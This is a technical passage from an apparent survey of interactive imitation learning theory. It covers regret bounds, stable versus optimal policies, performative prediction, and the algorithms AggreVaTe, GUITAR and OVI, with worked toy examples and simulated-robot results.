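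Li and Zhang (2024) drop this condition and allow any finite class. Their method, MFTPL-P, draws a random number of states from a covering distribution, labels each with an action chosen uniformly at random, and adds them to the real data. The covering distribution must include every state that a mixed policy might visit. More precisely, there must be a number σ such that no mixed policy visits a state more than 1/σ times as often as it is drawn from the covering distribution.

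For the car, the expert's states give σ = 1/11, because a car that always holds is at the edge eleven times as often as the expert. A distribution split evenly between centre and edge gives σ = 1/2. The number of annotations in the guarantee grows with 1/√σ, so using the expert's states would require about 2.3 times as many annotations as using the even split. In an unfamiliar environment, however, a learner may be unable to sample states from a distribution that covers everything its policies could reach.

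### How many annotations the guarantees require

The guarantees split the learner's extra cost into a part caused by the limits of the class and a part that more training removes. The table gives the order of the effort needed to reduce the second part to ε per episode. It omits constants, logarithms, and factors that depend on the size of the class, the number of actions, and the separator set or covering distribution.

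| Method | Expert annotations | Rounds | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | H⁴/ε² | 1 | 1 |
| LOGGER with MFTPL | μ²H²/ε² | μ²H²/ε² | μ⁴H⁴/ε⁴ |
| LOGGER with the predictive version | μ²H²/ε² | μH²/ε | μ²H⁵/ε³ |
| MFTPL-P | μ²H²/ε² | μ²H²/ε² | μ⁴H⁴/ε⁴ |

For H = 100, μ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to ten billion annotations for cloning and one million for the interactive methods. The ratio is H²/μ², so the interactive methods lose their advantage if the expert cannot recover from mistakes and μ is close to H. These figures are upper bounds on what each method needs, so they do not prove that cloning needs that many annotations.

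The predictive version in the third row relies on the fact that a small change in the weights changes the visited states only slightly. It first runs a provisional mixture, queries the expert on the states this mixture reaches, and uses the answers to estimate the next loss before setting the weights. Its total regret stays below a constant however many rounds it runs. It saves rounds only when ε is smaller than μ, and in the example it reduces a million rounds to 100,000. Li and Zhang also proved that the stricter goal of matching the best policy for each separate round is computationally intractable in general.

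In return, the interactive methods need far more computation than cloning. In the same example, the MFTPL bound allows for a trillion training runs, while cloning needs only one.

More data does not reduce the remaining part of the extra cost. For cloning, the bound on this part is quadratic, and was 909 for the car over 100 steps. For the interactive methods, the bound is μH times the lowest mismatch rate of any member of the class on the worst mixture of states the learner might meet. For the car, that rate is 0.5, so the bound is 50. Mixing therefore keeps the advantage of on-policy training without requiring a convex loss, but a bound of 50 is still weak for a 100-step episode.

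### Experiments with simulated robots

Li and Zhang tested the approach on four simulated robot locomotion tasks: Ant, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D. The expert in each task was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained by reinforcement learning, and its actions included random noise. In every round, each method received 50 more states labeled with expert actions. The interactive methods collected these states by running their current policy, while cloning took them from the expert's episodes. The actions were continuous and the training loss was squared error, so the experiments do not test the theorems directly.

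The first experiment used linear learners on Ant and Hopper, with mixtures of 25 policies. Adding 7 or 15 random examples to each policy's data beat DAgger in most cases, but adding many more made performance worse. The random examples worked better when their states came from earlier DAgger runs than from a uniform distribution over a large box. Using DAgger's states gave the method a somewhat unfair advantage, as Li and Zhang acknowledge, because those runs supplied information the other methods did not have.

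The final policy in these tests averaged its 25 members' actions. For linear learners this average is still in the policy class, so the improvement cannot come from the final policy being outside the class.

Next, Li and Zhang trained neural networks on all four tasks. In the realizable setting, the learner's class could represent the expert's average action in every state. In the misspecified setting, the learner's network had one hidden layer with only 4 units for Ant, 8 for Hopper, 12 for Half-Cheetah and 24 for Walker2D.

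They also introduced Bootstrap-DAgger, which needs no covering distribution. Each member of the ensemble trains on a random sample of the collected data, drawn with replacement and as large as the original dataset. Each sample omits about 37% of the examples and repeats some of the others, so the members train on different datasets.

With one member, Bootstrap-DAgger did worse than DAgger because bootstrapping left it with less data. With five members, it beat both DAgger and cloning everywhere except on Hopper in the realizable setting, where DAgger did equally well. Twenty-five members improved little on that and roughly matched MFTPL-P. The differences were especially clear for the small networks, where the mixtures learned faster and reached higher final rewards. Running time was about twice DAgger's with five members and about five times DAgger's with 25, so Li and Zhang recommend five.

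A mixture could help by averaging out its members' errors, or by visiting more useful states during training. To separate the two explanations, Li and Zhang swapped the datasets on Ant and Hopper. They trained a single policy on the data that five-member Bootstrap-DAgger had collected, and a five-member average on DAgger's data. The single policy did about as well as full Bootstrap-DAgger, while the average did no better than DAgger, so the benefit came from the data. Plots of the visited states suggest that the mixtures covered much the same regions as DAgger but reached those outside the expert's usual range in earlier rounds.

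The mixtures also helped in the realizable setting, where the impossibility theorem does not apply. Better exploration, rather than regret, could explain that result, so the experiments support mixing as a practical method more than they support the theory that led to it.

### The cost of acting at random

A mixed policy can behave worse than one of its members. At p = 0.1, the car stays at the edge for ten steps on average, and about one visit in eight lasts more than 20. The expert always leaves after one step. If each step at the edge adds a loss of 1, the mixture's average loss per step is 0.409 higher than the expert's. The policy that always steers back has the same loss as the expert, even though its mismatch rate is higher than the mixture's.

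Switching at every step can also interrupt a manoeuvre, as in the earlier obstacle example. A policy that always passes on the left and one that always passes on the right are both safe, but an equal mixture that switches between them at every step usually crashes. Drawing one policy per episode would be safe here, although it gives the car at the edge of its lane a mismatch rate of 0.955.

Removing the randomness after training may undo the benefit. If the car with p = 0.1 always took its more likely action, it would hold at every step and never leave the edge. For continuous actions, the learner can average the members' actions, which did slightly better than random draws in Li and Zhang's robot tests. But averaging is unsafe when members pass an obstacle on opposite sides.

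## Where repeated training settles

In the drifting-car problem, a policy that steers back with probability p = 0.1 has no regret, yet p = 0.246 gives a lower mismatch rate on the learner's own states. Training stays at 0.1 because each round compares policies on a fixed set of states, and no policy in the class does better on the states that the p = 0.1 car visits. Retraining can therefore at best reach a policy that further retraining would leave unchanged. Such a policy may be close to the best in its class or may be the worst, and some training sequences never settle.

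### Stable policies and optimal policies

The optimal policy minimises F(π, π), its loss on the states that it visits itself, which change along with the policy. A policy π is stable if no other member of the class has a lower loss on π's own states:

F(π, π) ≤ F(π, π′) for every π′ in Π.

For the drifting car under the mismatch rate, p = 0.1 is the only stable value, because the car splits its time equally between the centre and the edge only at that value.

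Under the squared loss, a stable p must equal the car's own share of time at the edge, so p = 0.1/(p + 0.1), which gives p ≈ 0.270.

| Policy | p | Mismatch rate on its own states | Squared loss on its own states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable under the mismatch rate | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| Optimal for the mismatch rate | 0.246 | 0.393 | 0.207 |
| Stable under the squared loss | 0.270 | 0.394 | 0.197 |
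| Optimal for the squared loss | 0.328 | 0.408 | 0.188 |

Retraining with the squared loss misses the squared-loss optimum by about 5%, but happens to end almost exactly at the optimum for the mismatch rate. Retraining with the mismatch rate itself ends much further from the mismatch-rate optimum.

Raising p from 0.1 to 0.11 shows where the missing improvement comes from. On the states of the p = 0.1 car, the mismatch rate stays at 0.5. But a car with p = 0.11 spends 47.6% of its time at the edge instead of 50%, and it makes most of its mistakes there, so its mismatch rate on its own states is 0.481. Supervised training misses this gain because it scores every policy on the same dataset, with the same number of edge states. A learner that can estimate how its actions change the states could account for the gain, as some methods for training language models do.

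The gap between stable and optimal policies is small if the class can imitate the expert well on the states any of its members visits. Suppose that for every policy π in the class, some policy in the class has a loss of at most ε̃ on the states π visits. A stable policy has the lowest loss in the class on the states it visits, so its loss there is at most ε̃. If the class contains a deterministic expert's policy, ε̃ is zero and every stable policy is optimal.

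### A stable policy that is the worst in its class

The skiing example from Li and Zhang has a large ε̃. In a run of ten steps, the policy that takes the easy route has a total cost of 1, and the policy that takes the fast route and misses the turn has a total cost of 9. Assume both policies otherwise act like the expert, so each makes one mistake per run.

| Policy | Mismatch rate on its own states | Average expert advantage on its own states | Total cost |
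|---|---|---|---|
| Easy route | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Fast route | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |

Both policies have the same on-policy mismatch rate, so the rate gives no reason to prefer either. Weighting each mistake by its expert advantage correctly favours the easy route.

Low-regret training still settles on the fast route under the expert advantage, and it also does so under the mismatch rate. The fast policy makes no mistakes on the easy policy's states, while the easy policy makes two on the fast policy's states, because it would have chosen differently at the start and would also have missed the turn. The fast policy is therefore better by one mistake per run whichever policy drives. Li and Zhang prove that mixed policies also end up with almost all their weight on the fast policy.

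The expert advantage of entering the fast route is zero because it is defined as if the expert takes over afterwards, and the expert can make the turn. More labels would not change this. The learner would need to know how well it would do if it continued along the fast route by itself, which is a reinforcement learning problem. Li and Zhang suspect that, without further assumptions about the expert, finding the best policy in the class may be as hard as reinforcement learning in the agnostic setting, where researchers have only limited positive results.

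### When the sequence converges

Training settles quickly in the skiing example. In other problems it may not settle even when the class contains a perfect policy.

Cheng and Boots give a two-step example that starts in state 0. The learner plays the same number x at both steps, and its first action moves the system to state θx. The expert always plays the current state's number. Only the second step has a loss, (θx − x)², so x = 0 gives zero loss and is both stable and optimal.

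Let θ be 10 and let training start at x = 1. The system moves to state 10, where the expert plays 10, so the second policy is x = 10. That policy leads to state 100, and the best fit to 10 and 100 is 55, so the third policy is x = 55. The fourth is x = 220. The cost, 81x², rises from 81 to nearly four million in these three rounds. Choosing the best policy from the run would return the first one. Any nonzero starting point leads to the same growth, and Cheng and Boots use the nonzero start to represent limited numerical precision. With θ = 0.5, the sequence is 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on, approaching 0.

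For a general problem, θ is defined as β/α. The curvature α measures how sharply the round loss rises around its minimum. The sensitivity β measures how fast the slope of the round loss changes as the policy in control changes. In the two-step example, α is 2 and β is 2θ, so the ratio equals the θ used there.

The proof that θ < 1 guarantees convergence follows the average distance S_n between the parameters of the newest policy and those of all earlier ones. The newest policy already minimises the total loss of the earlier rounds, so it moves only to the extent that round n differs from them. The slopes differ by at most βS_n, while the total loss after n rounds has a curvature of at least nα. The next policy is therefore at most θS_n/n away, and

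S_{n+1} ≤ (1 − (1 − θ)/n) · S_n.

If θ is below 1, the distances shrink towards zero, and the last policy's loss on its own states exceeds ε̃ by at most a constant times N^(2θ − 2). Ten times as many rounds reduce this excess by a factor of ten when θ = 0.5, but by a factor of only 1.6 when θ = 0.9. Cheng and Boots also prove that no better rate is possible in general. If each round supplies a fixed number of samples, m, an error of order 1/m remains, which is about the same as the error from testing all the policies to find the best one.

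Convergence can occur without this condition. For the drifting car under squared loss, θ is 10 over the whole class, because a small change in p near zero greatly changes how long the car stays at the edge. Starting from the expert's states, DAgger still produces the values 0.091, 0.307, 0.287 and 0.280, and then approaches 0.270. The ratio does not reflect the direction of a change. A car that steers back more often visits fewer edge states, so the next round of training lowers p again, whereas in the two-step example a larger x leads to states where the expert plays an even larger number.

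### Forcing convergence

Letting the expert take some of the steps while the learner collects data can reduce the ratio. Cheng and Boots show that if the expert acts with a fixed probability q at each of H steps, the sensitivity falls from β to (1 − q^H)β. To bring the ratio from θ to below 1, q must exceed (1 − 1/θ)^(1/H). For θ = 1.5 and H = 100, the expert would have to take about 99% of the steps, which is nearly behaviour cloning. The accompanying error bound is also too loose to be useful when q is that high.

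A second way is to add λ times the loss on the expert's own states to the training loss in every round. This increases the curvature and divides the ratio by 1 + λ. In the two-step example, the expert stays at 0, so the extra term is λx². With θ = 10 and λ = 19, retraining behaves as if θ were 0.5 and converges to the optimum.

The extra term works so well there because the optimum agrees with the demonstrations, but for the drifting car, the demonstrations pull the policy towards the cloned one. Meeting the convergence condition over the whole class requires λ above 9. With λ at 9, training settles at p = 0.126, where the mismatch rate is 0.457 instead of 0.394. Plain DAgger would have converged anyway.

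The sensitivity of a real system is rarely known in advance. In *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019) estimate the ratio during training by comparing how much each round's best policy differs from the previous round's with how much the driving policy changed. If the ratio is high, they strengthen a penalty on large weights.

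Experiments with the adaptive penalty used linear policies on simulated tasks, deliberately made unstable by increasing the force of each action. In cart-pole balancing, where the expert was a nonlinear controller, all the methods came close to the expert's cost when each push had a force of 2. At a force of 10, DAgger's performance fluctuated sharply from round to round, and the adaptive penalty reduced these fluctuations in most of ten trials with different starting angles. The penalty also steadied training for a simulated two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper, but the hopper travelled less far on average, because too strong a penalty favors small weights over imitating the expert.

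### Why a small bias speeds up learning

The bound by Yan and colleagues, roughly 1/N + √(ξ/N), falls faster as N grows when the policy class bias ξ is small, because a smooth, non-negative loss has a gentle slope wherever its value is small. If L is the largest curvature, the squared slope is at most 4L times the loss. For the squared loss (b − expert's action)², the squared slope is exactly four times the loss.

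The earlier regret bound for online gradient descent used the steepest slope for every round. With each round's own gradient g_n instead, it becomes

Regret ≤ D²/(2η) + (η/2)(‖g_1‖² + … + ‖g_N‖²).

D is again the starting distance from the best parameters and η the step size. Replacing each squared slope with 4L times that round's loss turns the sum into 4L times the learner's total loss, which equals Nξ plus the regret. With a suitable step size, this gives

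Regret/N of order LD²/N + D√(Lξ/N).

A good imitator thus makes small corrections in every round, so its total regret is low. If ξ is larger, the corrections stay large even near the best policy, because those from some states always move the parameters one way and those from others move them back.

Yan and colleagues checked the prediction in a cart-pole task. The learner copied the hidden layer of the expert's network and trained only the output layer, so its loss was convex in the parameters. They varied the bias by capping the size of the output weights at 0.10, 0.12 or 0.15. Without a cap, the weights ended training at a size of about 0.18. Over 500 rounds, the average loss fell slightly faster than 1/√N under the tightest cap, and the rate moved towards 1/N as they loosened the cap. They saw the same pattern when they trained the whole network, although the theorem does not cover that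 case.

### Dynamic regret

Ordinary regret compares the learner with one policy for all rounds. Dynamic regret compares it with the best policy for each round separately:

Dynamic regret = [F_1(π_1) − min over π of F_1(π)] + … + [F_N(π_N) − min over π of F_N(π)].

For the kart that holds its wheel at a fixed setting, the best settings for the three rounds are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. Their losses total 0.70 and the learner's total 0.99, so the dynamic regret is 0.29. The ordinary regret is 0.27, and dynamic regret can never be smaller than ordinary regret.

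A round adds nothing to the dynamic regret if its driving policy is stable. Lee and colleagues show that when θ < 1, the class has exactly one stable policy. If the parameters of two driving policies are a distance d apart, the best imitators on their states are at most θd apart, so repeated retraining converges to the stable policy. They also prove that the average dynamic regret goes to zero if the policies converge to the stable policy, and that if the average goes to zero, some subsequence of the policies converges to it.

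Under the same condition, DAgger's average dynamic regret falls as 1/N if θ is below one half and as N^(2θ − 2) if θ is above it. The guarantee for online gradient descent also requires 2θ to be smaller than the ratio of the loss's lowest curvature to its highest. If the highest curvature is four times the lowest, θ must be below 1/8.

Lee and colleagues prefer dynamic regret because ordinary regret averages over everything the learner has ever visited, including places that only a bad early policy would reach. A car could have low ordinary regret by following lanes well, even if it avoided collisions poorly. The same advantage appears as a smaller bias term in the cost bounds of Li and Zhang's 2022 paper. The term is smaller because, under dynamic regret, a policy has to fit the states of only one driver at a time rather than the combined states of many. In the two-step example with θ =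 10, no single x fits expert actions of both 10 and 100, but each can be fit perfectly on its own.

Low dynamic regret is still evidence only of stability. In the skiing example, the fast policy has zero dynamic regret in every round because it is the best imitator on its own states, yet its cost is nine times that of the easy policy.

The expert may also change during training, for example when a person is still getting used to a robot's controls. *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor* (Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2019) measures both kinds of regret against the final expert, even though earlier versions of the expert supplied the labels. The extra regret is at most proportional to the total distance between the labels the learner received and those the final expert would have given. If the expert's labels converge, the extra regret per round goes to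 zero.

### Why stable policies can be hard to find

Finding a stable policy resembles finding an equilibrium in a game. One player chooses the policy that determines the states, the other chooses the best imitator on those states, and a policy is stable if the second player can choose the same policy as the first. *Online Learning with Continuous Variations* (2019) studies a general setting in which the loss depends continuously on the learner's latest decision. As Lee and colleagues explain, achieving low dynamic regret in this setting is equivalent to solving certain equilibrium and fixed-point problems.

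Some equilibria are hard to compute. The standard example is a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, which is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. One always exists if players may randomise, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every game. The problem is complete for a class called PPAD, so an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem in the class.

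Li and Zhang (2022) show that achieving low dynamic regret in imitation learning is at least this hard. They turn any two-player game into a tree-shaped environment whose final states have costs based on the players' payoffs. A mixed policy with small dynamic regret in this environment encodes near-optimal strategies for both players. The result holds even if the learner has a training routine that finds the best policy in the class for any dataset. The same routine is enough to achieve low ordinary regret when the class has a small separator set, so the difficulty comes from dynamic regret's stricter comparison.

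### The same gap in performative prediction

Researchers in performative prediction study models whose use changes the data they later train on. A bank's credit model, for instance, affects what applicants report about themselves. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) defines a stable model as one that has the lowest loss of any model on the data it brings about, and an optimal model as one that minimises this loss when the data change with the model. These definitions match the two conditions on F(π, π), with expert-labelled states in place of applicants' data.

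*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) describes the distance between the stable and optimal points as a property of the problem, independent of the algorithm. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a known upper bound on it for strongly convex losses:

distance ≤ 2 · L_z · ε/γ.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, γ is the curvature of the loss, and L_z measures how strongly the loss depends on the data. The bound can be very loose. For the drifting car under squared loss, it allows a distance of 10, although p only ranges from 0 to 1 and the actual distance is 0.058.

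As in imitation learning, retraining converges if the data respond weakly and smoothly to the model and the loss is curved enough. Farina and Perdomo repeat an example in which the response is abrupt. For the kart, suppose the expert steers 0 everywhere the kart goes if the kart's setting b is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. No setting is stable, and a learner that trains only on the newest data alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A learner that keeps all its data, as DAgger does, produces 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, and approaches 0.5, which is also the optimum.

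Farina and Perdomo's main theorem explains why keeping the data helps. It shows that an equal-probability mixture of the models from a no-regret training run is stable on average, up to the average regret, however the data respond to the models. For imitation, the theorem adds little to the DAgger guarantee, because low regret already means that no single policy would have done much better on the combined states. In performative prediction, it removes the requirement in earlier results that the data respond smoothly. It also avoids a hardness result by Anagnostides and colleagues, who proved that finding a single stable model can be PPAD-hard even for smooth, strongly convex losses.

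If conditions also change for reasons unrelated to the model, the stable point moves. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that each round of retraining can still bring the model closer to the current stable point, but a large shift of this kind may move that point far away before the next round.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves that when the loss is convex, there are always mixtures, or random choices of model, that are arbitrarily close to stable. It also constructs a non-convex loss for which every mixture falls short of stability by at least 1/4. The shortfall is larger for the drifting car under the mismatch rate when the only two policies are always hold and always steer back. If the learner draws one of them for each episode, some single policy beats it by at least 0.45 on the combined states, whatever the probabilities.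 If the learner instead draws at every step, with a 10% chance of steering back, the shortfall is zero.

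## Weighting errors by what they cost

The mismatch rate counts a harmless difference from the expert and a crash as the same mistake. Ross and Bagnell illustrate this in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) with a road along the edge of a cliff. Suppose one learner stays on the road but differs from the expert in small ways at 10 of the 100 steps in an episode. Another drives over the cliff at the first step. After that, the learner keeps the wheel straight, as the expert would, so the two disagree only once. The second learner's on-policy mismatch rate is therefore 0.01, while the first learner's is 0.1. Training on the learner's own states doesn't help, because the expert is easiest to imitate after the car has gone off the cliff.

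### The expert advantage as a loss

If the loss in each state is the expert advantage of the learner's action, the performance difference lemma turns the on-policy objective into

E[A*(s, a)] = (J(π) − J(π*))/H, with s drawn from d_π and a from π(s).

Here s includes the step number, since the same mistake may add more cost early in an episode. The relation is exact, so it does not involve the recoverability constant μ, and the policy with the lowest loss also has the lowest cost in the class. If each small difference on the cliff road has a cost of 0.1 and the fall has a cost of 1 for every step of the episode, the careful learner has a loss of 0.01 and the other learner has a loss of 1.

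Weighting errors this way also helps the drifting car. The only mistake that adds to its loss is holding at the edge, which has an advantage of 0.909. If the car spends a share q of a round at the edge, the loss is 0.909q(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 1 for any q above zero. One round of training therefore finds the policy that always steers back, whose cost equals the expert's. The policy class bias is now zero, even though the class still does not contain the expert.

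If each unnecessary correction costs 0.05, no policy in the class is perfect. Always steering back is still the best choice, with an extra cost of about 0.045 per step. At p = 0.246, where the on-policy mismatch rate is lowest, the extra cost is 0.207.

### AggreVaTe

Ross and Bagnell's algorithm AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) trains in rounds like DAgger but collects costs instead of action labels. Each training episode has four stages:

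1. Pick a step t between 1 and H at random.
2. Let the current policy act for the first t − 1 steps.
3. Take a trial action at step t, for example one chosen uniformly at random.
4. Let the expert finish the episode, and add up the cost from step t onwards.

The result estimates Q*_t(s, a), the expert's cost-to-go after that action. It differs from the advantage only by the cost-to-go of the expert's own action. That term is the same for every trial action, so both quantities rank the actions identically. The learner then trains on the examples from all rounds. It can fit a regression that predicts the cost of each action, then choose the action with the lowest predicted cost.

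AggreVaTe needs much more from the expert than DAgger does. Someone has to measure the task's cost, and the expert has to take control wherever the learner has ended up. A 100-step episode gives DAgger up to 100 labels, but it gives AggreVaTe only one noisy estimate of one action's cost. An expert that can calculate every action's cost directly, such as a planning program, avoids this problem.

With unlimited data in each round, the best policy found satisfies

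J(π) − J(π*) ≤ H · (policy class bias + Regret/N),

plus a term that vanishes as N grows. The bias is now the class's lowest average excess cost-to-go on the training states, compared with the cheapest action in each state. Learning the costs by regression weakens the bound. For uniformly random trial actions, Ross and Bagnell prove that the extra cost is at most about 2H√(A · e), where A is the number of actions and e is the excess squared error of the predictions. With two actions and 100 steps, e must be about 0.00001 to guarantee an extra cost below 1.

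### Following the gradient of the expert's costs

Retraining a large neural network on all past data in every round is slow. Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, instead adjust the network a little after each batch of episodes, in the direction that lowers

E[A*(s, a) · ln π(a | s)],

where s and a come from the current policy's episodes and stay fixed during the update. The step makes actions with a positive advantage less likely and actions with a negative advantage more likely. Policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning use almost the same formula, except that the advantage there assumes that the learner carries on afterwards. As with DAgger, the guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

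A negative advantage means that the learner's action is better than the expert's, so this method can outperform a flawed expert. In simulated control tasks, the learner beat its expert by 25% in CartPole, 5.8% in Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) and 13.7% on a two-legged walker. It reached 97% of the expert's performance on a one-legged hopper. In another version of Acrobot, the learner received only the positions of the links, while the expert received the full state. A network with memory reached 92% of the expert's performance, while reinforcement learning without an expert made no progress.

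Sun and colleagues also trained networks to parse handwritten algebra from images, and measured the share of symbols attached to the right place in the parse tree. A network with memory scored 0.924 with their method and 0.813 with cloning. A network without memory, which saw only a few recent symbols, scored 0.851 with their method and 0.325 with cloning. An earlier DAgger system had scored 0.832, but it used a different kind of policy, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

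The expert's values can also greatly reduce the exploration needed. In a branching tree with S states and costs only at the ends of the branches, Sun and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning has a total regret of at least order √(SN) over N episodes. AggreVaTe's regret is at most of order ln S, because comparing the expert's values for going left and right at each fork rules out half of the remaining tree.

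### An oracle that cannot tell the routes apart

AggreVaTe calculates costs as if the expert takes over after the trial action, so it would still choose the fast route for the skier who cannot make the difficult turn. Ross and Bagnell acknowledged this limitation when they introduced the algorithm. SEARN avoids it in principle by letting the current policy finish the episode instead. But Ross and Bagnell consider such runs impractical for much of imitation learning, and say that SEARN's users usually use the expert's costs instead.

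A better algorithm cannot solve the problem in general. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, considers a learner with a value oracle, which returns the exact cost-to-go Q*(s, a) for any state and action. If the class contains the expert, AggreVaTe needs a number of episodes of order

(H²/ε²) · ln(|Π|/δ)

to come within ε of the expert's cost with probability 1 − δ, when the total cost of an episode is at most 1. It calls the oracle once per action in each episode. For 30 steps, a billion policies, ε = 1/4 and δ = 0.05, this is about 340,000 episodes, ignoring constants.

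If the expert is outside the class, the number can be of order |Π|, or a billion in this example. Li's proof sketch uses a problem that works like a maze followed by a quiz:

- For the first H − 1 steps, the learner turns left or right at a junction. One secret list of turns wins.
- A learner that follows the secret list until the last turn and then turns the wrong way loses.
- Every other list leads to a quiz, where the learner gets one of 2^H yes/no questions at random and wins by answering correctly.

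The cost is 0 for a win and 1 for a loss. The expert knows every answer and the secret list, so it always wins. Each policy in the class follows its own fixed list of turns and answers "no" to every question. One of them follows the secret list, so it always wins. If half the correct answers are "no", nearly all the others win half the time.

The expert can win after either turn at almost every junction, so the oracle returns a cost of 0 for both turns. The two costs differ only at the last junction on the secret route. To find that junction, the learner has to test on the order of |Π| junctions. It could instead learn the quiz, but the answers are unrelated to one another, so it would need on the order of 2^H of them. The learner faces the same choice even with a simulator that can start from any state.

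AggreVaTe's bound still holds here, but it guarantees very little. Every policy in the class, including the one with the secret list, answers half the quiz questions wrong. All policies therefore have the same loss on the states a losing policy visits, and H times the policy class bias is one half.

Li notes that the result also holds for an expert who only names an action, since a learner could work out a best action from the values. This assumes that the expert's choice between equally good turns doesn't reveal the secret list. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite the same result from an earlier paper by Zeyu Jia, Gene Li and others.

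The theorem concerns guarantees that measure misspecification by cost, so that a policy class counts as good if it contains one low-cost policy. It is still possible to prove guarantees that measure misspecification by how much the class's behaviour differs from the expert's. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove one for STILE, an algorithm that selects the policy whose visited states and actions are closest to the demonstrations. STILE has to know the environment's dynamics and compare every pair of policies, which is impossible for a class of neural networks. Its guarantee would also be weak in the maze, because even a policy that reaches the quiz by the expert's route gives the wrong answer half the time.

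### GUITAR

GUITAR, by Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, avoids the lower bound by assuming that the policy class is flexible enough to make most of the improvements that matter. It doesn't need to query the expert. It is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a cost function from demonstrations and trains a policy to lower that cost.

GUITAR alternates between two updates. The first adjusts the cost function so that it assigns higher costs to the learner's episodes than to the expert's. The second improves the policy, working backwards from the last step of the episode. For each step, it starts the learner in states recorded at that point in the demonstrations and selects the policy with the lowest cost when the policies already trained for later steps finish the episode. Because it starts from recorded states, which is known as resetting, the learner doesn't have to find useful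 situations by trial and error.

The learner finishes these episodes itself, so training no longer assumes that the expert will take over. When choosing a route, a skier trained this way takes into account the turn they would miss on the fast one.

The measure of misspecification also uses the learner's own advantages. For a policy π and a cost function, the saving is how much the cost falls when the action at one step is changed and π controls every later step. The policy completeness error ε_Π is the difference between two average savings on the expert's states: the saving from choosing the best action freely in each state, and the largest saving that a policy in the class can achieve. It is measured for the worst choice of π and cost function. The error can be zero even if the class lacks the expert, because the class only has to match the savings, not the actions.

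With unlimited demonstrations, the average policy over n rounds has an extra cost of at most

Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln M / n),

where ε is the accuracy of each policy update and M is the number of candidate cost functions. The last two terms shrink with more computation, whereas the first is fixed by the problem. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues stress that the first term grows only linearly with H. However, an episode costs at most H, so the bound is informative only if ε_Π is well below 1. That is a strong requirement for a worst case over every policy and cost function. They also acknowledge that the measure doesn't capture whether a policy can recover from its own mistakes.

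Resetting to the expert's states creates a further problem under misspecification. A humanoid robot may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without being able to reach that point. The skier would practise on the fast route and might be unprepared for the easy one. GUITAR can therefore also reset to states recorded from other policies. According to the theory, the reset states should cover those visited by the best policy in the class.

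Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. A wall blocked the expert's route, so the learner had to reach the goal by a different corridor. They compared GUITAR with cloning, inverse reinforcement learning without resets, and FILTER, which resets to the expert's states. GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the maze. In a milder version, a limit of 50 steps kept the learner out of the second half of the maze, and GUITAR's lead over FILTER was smaller.

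A third experiment changed the bodies of a simulated humanoid and the four-legged robot, for example by making the humanoid's right thigh 50% larger. Placing the learner in the expert's states would have deformed its body, which ruled out FILTER. GUITAR learned faster than the method without resets, and cloning did badly throughout.

In all three experiments, GUITAR's reset states came from the best policy the learner could follow, so someone had already trained the kind of policy the learner was meant to find. The results show that good reset states help a great deal, but in practice a designer may have only worse recordings.

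### Values can be simpler than actions

Viano and colleagues assume that the learner can represent the expert's value function, but not necessarily the expert's policy. Their algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning), uses a class 𝒬 of candidate value functions that must include Q*.

This can be a much weaker requirement. For example, if passing an obstacle on either side is equally safe, the value function doesn't depend on which side the expert chooses. Viano and colleagues construct a case in which the learner sees a string of n bits, and the expert applies a complicated rule to the bits to choose between two safe actions. A third action is unsafe. A class with two adjustable numbers can represent the expert's values whatever the rule is, but a policy class that covers every possible rule needs at least 2^(2ⁿ − n − 1) policies, which is 2^1013 for ten bits. If one of the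 safe actions were better than the other, the values would also depend on the rule, and the value class would lose this size advantage.

### The game behind OVI

AggreVaTe has to observe costs because it doesn't know Q*. OVI instead guards against every candidate in 𝒬, an approach that *Of Moments and Matching* had proposed. Since Q* is one of the candidates, the performance difference lemma gives

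J(π) − J(π*) ≤ sum over steps h of max over Q in 𝒬 of E[Q_h(s, π) − Q_h(s, π*)],

where s comes from the states that π visits at step h, and Q_h(s, π) is the average value of π's actions. Anyone who knows the expert's actions in those states can calculate the right-hand side without seeing a single cost.

Minimising it is a game between two players. The value player picks the candidate under which the learner's actions score worst relative to the expert's, and the policy player shifts probability away from the actions that score badly under that candidate.

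If the policy changed at every step of the episode at once, the states would change during the game. OVI therefore trains one step of the episode at a time, as forward training does. For each step h from 1 to H:

1. Run the finished policies for the earlier steps many times, and ask the expert for an action in each state reached at step h.
2. Start with a policy that gives every action the same probability.
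3. Find the candidate Q under which the learner's actions cost the most compared with the expert's on these states.
4. Multiply the probability of each action by e^(−ηQ), where η is a step size, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.
5. Repeat the last two operations K times, and keep the average of the policies as the final policy for step h.

Suppose the learner can go left, right or straight, and the only candidate in 𝒬 assigns a cost of 1 to going straight and 0 to the other two actions. With η = 1, the probability of going straight falls from 0.33 to 0.16, then 0.06, then 0.02 over three updates. Left and right keep equal probabilities, even if the expert always chooses between them by an elaborate rule. A cloned policy would have to learn that rule to match the expert.

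OVI comes within ε of the expert's cost after a number of queries of order

H⁵ · Q_max⁴ · ln A · ln(|𝒬|/δ)/ε⁴,

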